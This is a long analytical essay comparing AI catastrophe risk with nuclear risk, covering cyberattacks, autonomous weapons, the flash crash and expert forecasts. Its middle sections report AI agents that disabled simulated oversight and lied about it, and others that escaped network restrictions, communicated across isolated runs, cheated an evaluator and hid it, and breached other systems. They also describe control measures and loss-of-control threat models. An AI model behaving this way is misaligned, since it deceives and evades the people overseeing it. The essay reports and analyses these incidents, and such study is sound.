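The record is also too short to be very comforting. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only eight months ago. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack had been 50% since then, there would have been a 63% chance of seeing none in those eight months. In the decades before that, human hackers also had good reasons to attack infrastructure and never caused a catastrophe, but this is much less informative about what they could do with these models than about what they could do without them.

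### Attack and defense

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to find software flaws. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Since then, models have become much better at finding flaws, so which side benefits more depends increasingly on how quickly defenders fix them.

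Early access helps only if defenders can find a flaw, write a repair and install it everywhere before attackers get a similar model. AISI's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models suggests a head start of four to seven months, or less if a rival state's laboratory is closer behind or someone steals the model. That is plenty of time for a web browser that updates itself overnight, but it may be far too little for a water plant with twenty-year-old control equipment that the operator can't easily switch off. Publishing a repair can also increase the danger for those who install it late, because it shows attackers where the flaw was.

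Anthropic has since extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. It also offers a newer model to vetted defenders, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These programs can protect many people who never join them, since a repair to a common operating system reaches all its users. They do less for a hospital or utility that lacks the staff to install the repair. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of these companies sell both the AI and the protection against it, but government agencies have given similar warnings. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install repairs within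 hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

In the longer term, defenders have an advantage because they can run the best model on their software before they release it, and the flaws they fix stay fixed. Attackers probably benefit more during the transition, especially against old equipment, which is common in the infrastructure whose failure could kill people.

Weaknesses in cryptography are harder to repair because the flaw is in the mathematics. Organizations have to replace the algorithm, sometimes along with the hardware that runs it. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch to post-quantum algorithms by the end of 2030, while US agencies have until 2035 to finish. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become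 good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms and could learn which new ones were sound.

Switching does nothing for messages that an enemy has already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule for this problem is that a secret is in danger if

**x + y > z**

where x is how many years the secret must last, y is how many years the switch will take, and z is how many years it will be before an enemy can break the old algorithm. If a government finishes switching in four years and its last messages under the old system must stay secret for another ten, nobody must be able to break that system for 14 years. Planners used to estimate z mainly from progress in quantum computers. They now also have to guess what the next AI model will find.

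## Could autonomous weapons or AI agents cause a catastrophe nobody ordered?

Machines might also start a catastrophe that nobody decided on, whereas a president who launches on a false alarm or a hacker who shuts down a power grid has made a decision. Autonomous weapons on two sides could fire at each other and escalate before their commanders could intervene. If the clash turned nuclear, it would count towards m × N. AI agents could act outside their instructions and do enormous damage without a war, which would count towards A.

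### Weapons that pick their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition, armed forces have had them for decades. The Phalanx gun, in service on US warships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it automatically, because a sailor might react too late. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. In 2021, UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The investigators did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets.

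In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some drones therefore use software to steer themselves for the last few hundred meters after the pilot has picked a target. A person still chooses the target, but jamming gives armies a strong reason to let software do that too. Diplomats have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2014.

US Army Patriot air-defense batteries killed three friendly airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, despite human supervision. On March 23, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the plane as a missile homing in on its radar. The battery received no identification signal from the plane, and the soldiers operating it had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American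 F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. On April 2, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also pointed out that, with 41,000 flights and more than 60 Patriot units, there had been millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly plane for a threat. If there were three million, an error rate of one in a million would produce three mistakes.

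More human involvement would not necessarily have helped. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they thought it was a fighter descending towards them. The ship's computer had recorded it climbing. The 2003 mistakes did not turn into a battle because everyone involved was on the same side and could soon find out what had happened, whereas an enemy would have had good reason to keep shooting.

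### The 2010 flash crash

The usual model for runaway escalation between machines is the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010. Share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour that afternoon, mostly because of automated trading. The timeline below is based on the investigation by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
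| 2:41 | High-speed trading programs that have been buying the contracts begin to sell them too |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price of the contracts falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The high-speed programs trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically halts trading in the contracts for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
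| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The high-speed programs increased that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, so the fund's program sold faster. Each program did what its designers wanted, but the programs' reactions to one another caused the damage. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Buyers and sellers made more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from what the shares had been worth moments before, some at a penny.

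The regulators took almost five months to publish this explanation, and not everyone accepts it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders, and researchers still disagree about how much those orders contributed. Paul Scharre and other analysts call the military version a "flash war", and commanders in one would have minutes to work out what was happening.

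A simple invented model shows what an accidental war would depend on. Two fleets of autonomous weapons meet, and one fires by mistake. Ten seconds later, the other replies with r times as much force, and so on. After n replies, the latest attack is r^n times the size of the first.

| Size of each reply (r) | After 1 minute (6 replies) | After 5 minutes (30 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
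| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 237 |

Speed is dangerous only if r, the size of each reply relative to the attack it answers, is above 1. If r is below 1, the fighting dies out, and faster machines end it sooner. Otherwise the attacks keep growing, and the outcome depends on how quickly commanders intervene. Requiring a person to approve every reply would help just by slowing the exchange. At two minutes per approval, there would be only two replies in the first five minutes, so even with r at 1.2, the latest attack would be 1.4 times the size of the first.

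Nobody knows what r would be in a real clash. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by the research organization RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems caused unintended escalation. That makes the danger plausible, but one game is little evidence of how common such escalation would be.

### No referee

The comparison with markets is weakest when it comes to stopping the programs. The futures exchange could stop them all at once, whatever their owners wanted, and no trader gained an advantage from the halt. No one has the power to halt two opposing armed forces in this way. Governments can telephone each other and agree to hold fire, but that takes much longer than five seconds, and each has to trust the other to stop.

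Exchanges also canceled the most absurd trades that evening, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Trading programs interact every day, so their designers learn from thousands of ordinary sessions, while two rival navies' software may never interact before the first real clash. But a flash war would probably run out of ammunition within range before it reached the largest number in the table, because each missile can be used only once, whereas programs can trade the same contract back and forth indefinitely.

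Without a referee, each side could limit its own weapons, for example by making drones stop after a set number of shots until a person authorizes them to continue. Trading firms have learned to do something similar. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes because its staff could not shut it down in time. But commanders would be tempted to switch off the limit in the very crisis it was meant for, because a navy that stops shooting may lose ships to one that doesn't.

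### From a clash to a nuclear war

A flash war at sea would almost certainly have to turn nuclear to become a global catastrophe, and unless a state had automated its launch system, a person would still have to decide to use nuclear weapons. The most likely reason for doing so is entanglement. Autonomous weapons searching a wide area for radars or submarines might destroy some that also served nuclear forces, and the state under attack would not know that no human had chosen those targets. A government that lost much of its fleet in ten minutes might also fear that its nuclear forces were next.

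In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put a 5% chance on US–Russian fighting with 500 deaths by 2030, and thought such fighting would roughly triple the 5% risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045. If autonomous weapons doubled the chance of that fighting to 10%, the overall risk would rise from 5% to about 5.6%, an m of 1.1. If the speed of the weapons also made such fighting twice as likely to end in nuclear catastrophe, the risk would be about 7.1%, an m of 1.4. This rough estimate treats several medians as one person's answers and ignores China. Still, it suggests that machine-speed escalation could add noticeably to nuclear risk without coming close to doubling it, unless it also made many other wars more likely.

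### A bomb does not pursue goals

Designers of nuclear weapons had to worry about accidental detonation, but not about a warhead trying to get around its own safeguards. An AI agent might do this because it works towards a goal, and many goals are easier to reach with more access, more computing power and more time before someone switches it off. If a safeguard is in the way, getting past it may become part of the task. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this argument is conditional. Control over resources might help a system achieve something else, but it does not follow that every capable system must seek power or resist people who intervene. The argument also doesn't require malice or consciousness, only a system that is good at finding ways to finish a task.

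Like AI agents, the people in nuclear forces pursue goals, and governments have guarded against them for decades with precautions such as the three-officer rule on the Soviet submarine B-59. Such rules work because the officers are different people, with different fears and opinions. Three copies of one AI model might all make the same mistake, just as two sensors that depend on the same software might, so agents checking other agents may provide less protection than one would expect from their number.

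In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues use "loss of control" for the severe form of this problem, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They think this would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them enough access to do harm. In February 2026, they concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

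In the laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and later made false statements about it. Models had also become good at recognizing when they were being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of safety. But agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not complete some of the main steps needed to keep copies of themselves running. Some of the experts considered human extinction plausible, while others expected that AI would never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior.

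### The summer of 2026

Some of that assessment went out of date within months. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident published in September by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, calls it one of the clearest real-world warnings so far. The brief gives no probability of a severe loss of control, but it notes that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

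Other incidents were milder. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes OpenAI agents that went beyond their instructions while collecting information from federal websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In another, they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Transluce, an AI evaluation organization, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

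It is hard to say how common such behavior is. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by AISI, logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But the project relies on what users post on X, and the Hugging Face breach probably made people more likely to post. California sued OpenAI in November and alleges at least 80 escapes from test environments.

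Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that calling software "rogue" makes agents sound human and obscures more important issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, since these incidents can be explained without any wish to rebel. But a program that breaks into another company's computers to do better on a test poses the same risk whatever we call it.

### OpenAI's pause

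OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. It was the company's second pause in about three months. The first lasted two weeks and followed the Hugging Face breach. Condon reported at the time that OpenAI decided on the second pause hours after disclosing the problems with government websites on September 25, but OpenAI later said the pause had started five days earlier. If that is right, the public learned of the pause when it was almost half over.

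The company has since changed how it trains and tests its models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported one of the main changes on October 23. OpenAI described the rest in November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes:

- The most capable models train without live internet access.
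- Teams of models try to escape from the isolated environments, so that staff can find the gaps first.
- If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and it also stops the output if the central system itself fails.
- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model, and another before its public release.

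These are real improvements. Under the rules that Fortune (2026) reported in August, monitors had up to 30 minutes to raise an alert after detecting something worrying, and staff then had 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm, so the two steps could take up to an hour, longer than the whole flash crash. But the 35 seconds start only when the order to halt is given, so someone or something must notice the problem first.

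The August rules sensibly require staff to stop the run if they can't explain an alert in time. A state with a launch-on-warning posture, by contrast, is under pressure to fire when it can't explain an alarm. OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms, unlike any nuclear power, because an unnecessary pause delays its work by some days.

The safeguards are strictest during research, when people have little use for the model yet. After the first review, employees can give a model access to the internet and company systems, because an agent needs that access to be useful. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach, and it expects to need more pauses. Its rules do not cover agents that run on other companies' models.

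### How an incident could become a catastrophe

Breaking into a company is very far from killing 800 million people, and Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps in between. A civilization-scale catastrophe requires a dangerous process to have serious effects in the real world, those effects to spread widely, and attempts to stop them to fail. An outcome such as extinction also requires survival and recovery to fail. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the whole sequence. The Hugging Face incident had real effects and spread from one company to another, but then people stopped it.

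RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers found that AI was unlikely to do so on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

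Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, explained the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. People are numerous, spread out and adaptable, so killing all of them is very hard. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave some 800,000 survivors. An AI system would also have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people's help while hiding its purpose, and then keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat.

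This is good evidence that building a very capable AI system would not easily lead to extinction. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a global catastrophe, which requires only that one person in ten die, whether or not humanity recovers. By RAND's standard, nuclear war isn't much of an extinction risk either, so we can't conclude from the report that AI is less dangerous than nuclear war. An AI system that had already taken lasting control would also have plenty of time, so it wouldn't need to kill everyone in one attack.

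Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, dispute an earlier part of the argument, that people would put an unproven agent in charge of something critical. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organizations adapt slowly. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, which people grant or withhold. They argue that an agent would first have to prove reliable in less important work, where one that followed its goal in absurdly destructive ways would fail. They expect familiar methods to keep agents under control, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic shutoffs.

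The events of 2026 bear on several of the premises behind these arguments.

| Premise | Evidence from 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can work for long periods without help | They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more | Much stronger than in February |
| Agents break rules without anyone telling them to | OpenAI's agents did so on real networks, not only in staged tests | Stronger |
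| Agents can break into protected systems | Two Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run | Stronger |
| People could not regain control | People ended the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's monitors caught the September one | Unsupported so far |
| Familiar controls are enough | Isolation failed, but monitoring and pauses worked | Mixed |
| People give agents power only after a long trial | Companies already let new agents into valuable internal systems | Weaker |

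Over the past year, the evidence about what AI agents can do has mostly strengthened the case for concern, while the evidence that people would be unable to stop them has hardly changed. Serious accidents are therefore much more plausible than they were a year ago. The case for a catastrophe still depends on an agent resisting a determined effort to shut it down, and on people having connected it to a system whose failure could kill millions.

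The normal-technology view has held up better for hospitals and power plants than for the AI companies themselves. An AI company can use a new model for AI research almost as soon as training ends, without waiting for regulators or customers. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" on its scale for AI self-improvement, EconoTimes reported. If using models this way speeds up AI research, capabilities could improve faster than companies learn to control them, although a growing gap would not by itself mean that the controls had become inadequate.

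Armed forces are another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because so much of it is secret and the competition works differently. A hospital can test an agent on paperwork for years before letting it near patients, but an army losing drones to jamming may feel it can't wait.

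## Do forecasters rate the risk from AI above the risk from nuclear war?

Estimating A, the yearly risk that AI adds by routes other than nuclear war, requires judgment, so researchers have asked AI experts and superforecasters for their estimates. In 2022, AI experts rated the risk from AI higher than nuclear experts rated the risk from nuclear war, while superforecasters considered nuclear war the bigger threat. Experts' 2026 estimates depend on how fast AI improves.

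### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. They are still useful for comparing AI with nuclear weapons because the tournament used the same threshold for both, the death of a tenth of humanity. The AI medians below come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear medians come from the Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

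| Cause of catastrophe | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. However, they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100 (0.38% compared with 0.074%), which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. These medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. Both groups also gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, perhaps because they thought AI risk was already receiving less money.

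The experts' figures are harder to combine. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI experts' 12% and the nuclear experts' 8% already add up to 20%, which leaves nothing for pandemics. Medians from different groups don't have to add up to the overall median. Specialists may also overrate the danger they study, though the nuclear experts show no sign of this, since experts from other fields also gave 8%. The two groups may plausibly have counted some of the same wars, because participants named nuclear weapons as one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

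### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about two possible futures for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

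| AI progress | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | About 30% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

Forecasters rated the risk from AI five times higher over the century if AI progress is rapid, and more than twelve times higher for the period up to 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to make governments take protective measures first.

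In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of that, about 5 remain for nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes, which would mean these experts rate AI well above nuclear war in that scenario.

The two risks are much closer in the slow future. If AI's 2% is about 30% of the total risk, the total is about 6.7%, and other causes make up 4.7%. LEAP did not report a separate figure for nuclear war, but in 2022 the superforecasters attributed about 58% of the non-AI risk to it. The same share here would put nuclear war at 2.7%, slightly above AI. This calculation treats the medians as if one person had given them all and uses a ratio from a different group, so the small difference doesn't mean much.

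The real world is probably somewhere between the two. AI is already well beyond an assistant in mathematics and much of programming, but not in physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all desk work, in 2050 if it arrives this century. If p is the chance of the rapid future and the slow one is the only alternative, then

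**AI risk by 2100 = 10% × p + 2% × (1 − p)**

This is higher than the superforecasters' 4% estimate for nuclear war when p is above 25%, but higher than the nuclear experts' 8% estimate only when p is above 75%.

### Smaller disasters

LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems.

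The experts' 62% is weak evidence about the risk of a global catastrophe, because a single plane crash can kill 50 people. They put that risk at between 1% and 5% by 2050, depending on the pace of progress. The superforecasters' 70% is more informative, because it shows that they expect serious AI accidents at least as much as the experts do. Complacency about AI therefore doesn't fully explain their low figures in 2022, which may have had more to do with how hard it is to kill 800 million people.

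The MIT and University of Queensland survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks far more alarming than LEAP. Its 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. They put the probability at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. They estimated that cost-effective precautions by governments and companies would lower the first two to about 12%, but would not bring any of the 24 below 5%.

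Those experts were given a much lower threshold for a catastrophe. An event counted if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democracy, whereas the tournament and LEAP required 800 times as many deaths. The 12.8% for false information makes more sense if many experts were thinking about democracy rather than deaths. The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the tournament and LEAP reported medians. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, where they may be especially worried.

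Saeri and colleagues say the lower threshold makes comparison with the tournaments difficult. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the 24 figures, since the categories overlap. For example, treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9^18), but none of the experts gave that estimate.

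A lower threshold would raise the nuclear figures too. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, but a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people. A fair comparison with the MIT survey would need nuclear forecasts that use the survey's threshold of deaths, losses and political damage.

### Yearly risks side by side

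The tournament and LEAP do share a threshold, so comparing them makes more sense. The table spreads each forecast evenly over the years from the survey to 2100.

| Year | Forecasters | Cause of catastrophe | By 2100 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | AI | 12% | 0.16% |
| 2026 | LEAP experts, rapid progress | AI | 10% | 0.14% |
| 2022 | Nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.11% |
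| 2022 | Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.03% |
| 2026 | LEAP experts, slow progress | AI | 2% | 0.03% |

The estimated risk from AI is about a third higher than the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war if AI progress is rapid, and about a quarter of that estimate if progress is slow. In 2022, experts' estimates were about twice those of superforecasters for nuclear war and more than five times theirs for AI. The difference with rapid progress is small compared with these disagreements, but the fourfold difference with slow progress is larger than the disagreement about nuclear war.

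The averages also don't show how the risk changes over time. If AI progress is rapid, the LEAP experts' figures imply a risk of 0.21% a year until 2050 and 0.11% a year afterwards. The nuclear experts' estimate was almost constant, at about 0.12% a year until 2050 and 0.10% afterwards. By these estimates, rapid progress would make AI nearly twice as dangerous as nuclear war until 2050 and about equally dangerous afterwards.

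The participants made the nuclear forecasts four years ago, in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when fear of nuclear war was unusually high. Since then, New START has expired and India has attacked Pakistani bases with probable nuclear roles. It is hard to say whether they would give a higher or lower number today.

The panels also differ. The LEAP experts' 10% assumes rapid progress, yet it is lower than the 12% that the AI experts of 2022 gave without that assumption. This is probably because the panels had different members, since AI has improved too quickly since 2022 for growing confidence in slow progress to be the reason. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually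 interested in the subject.

Double counting could change the ranking, because a nuclear war triggered by AI would belong in both the AI and the nuclear figures. Nobody has asked the LEAP experts what share of the AI catastrophes they had in mind were nuclear wars. If it were a fifth, excluding those wars would lower the AI figure for rapid progress from 0.14% to 0.11% a year, the same as the nuclear experts' figure.

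### Can people forecast such small numbers?

People rarely have to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% one, and the wording of a question can greatly affect their answers. When the tournament's researchers asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. A likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever numbers a question brings to mind. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 99. A member of the institute's staff thought the experts and superforecasters were less susceptible, but the tournament did not test this.

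Forecasters' general outlook also affects their estimates. Participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pandemics too. This is a reason to give more weight to how each person ranks AI and nuclear risk than to either figure alone, and to be cautious about comparing AI experts with nuclear experts.

The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The five AI experts who did this best gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all 30 AI experts. Five is a very small group, and, as with the 2024 nuclear survey, there is little evidence that this skill carries over to forecasting distant events.

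More discussion did not close the gap between people who worry about AI and those who don't. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. They forecast the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to policymakers and the public beginning to pay attention to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments.

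The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to other species. Neither starting point is easy to test. The sceptics still took the danger seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

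### Forecasters have underestimated speed

Outsiders can check forecasters' record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions that had known answers. On the four about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of those results was an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

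Forecasts since then have also often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

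According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters did better on several 2025 benchmarks, where their median forecasts were close to the results. The exception was Cybench, which tests hacking, one of the skills most relevant to catastrophe. Forecasters underestimated that result by 20 percentage points.

A forecast of catastrophe combines a guess about how fast AI will improve with a guess about what happens if it improves quickly. The forecasts that Todd scored, on benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, test only the first guess. People underestimated AI's abilities, which is a good reason to think that rapid progress is more likely, and raising p from 25% to 75% in the formula above doubles the AI risk from 4% to 8%. This doesn't affect the 10%, which already assumes rapid progress. Whether that number should be 1% or 30% depends on how AI systems behave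 and how well people respond.

People have not consistently underestimated AI's social effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning and then become agents. Kokotajlo also expected a great surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than he had feared. A few such cases don't show that people generally exaggerate harm, but they do show that someone can be very good at predicting AI's capabilities and much worse at predicting its effects on society.

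Results on the 38 scored questions can't be used to tell whose risk estimates to trust. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The concerned participants and the sceptics of 2023 largely agreed that AI would become very powerful, and both groups gave it about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important intellectual work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, what goals it would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would react.

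One of the best tests the forecasters found was whether an independent evaluator would show by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for, though people were able to stop those agents.

AI may soon help with forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions like those in LEAP, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if AI progress were rapid.

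Some forecasts of harm can be tested much sooner than 2100. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median LEAP expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 in the slow future and $31 billion in the rapid one, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion for 2031. The 2026 figure will be a noisy test, because the $6 billion gap between the forecasts is smaller than the $6.3 billion hackers stole from Binance in October 2026, according to The Record. The 2031 figure should be more informative, at least about fraud, because the gap grows to $24 billion.

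## Which nuclear institutions worked, and do their lessons apply to AI?

People who want governments to control AI often cite nuclear weapons, which governments have limited but not abolished. Since 1946, governments have tried international ownership, a hotline, a treaty against the spread of the weapons, inspections, and limits on the two largest arsenals. International ownership never got started, and the other methods have worked to very different degrees.

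### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not keep countries from making bombs in secret. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every nuclear activity with a military use. It would spread its plants among several countries so no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would hand over its weapons in stages.

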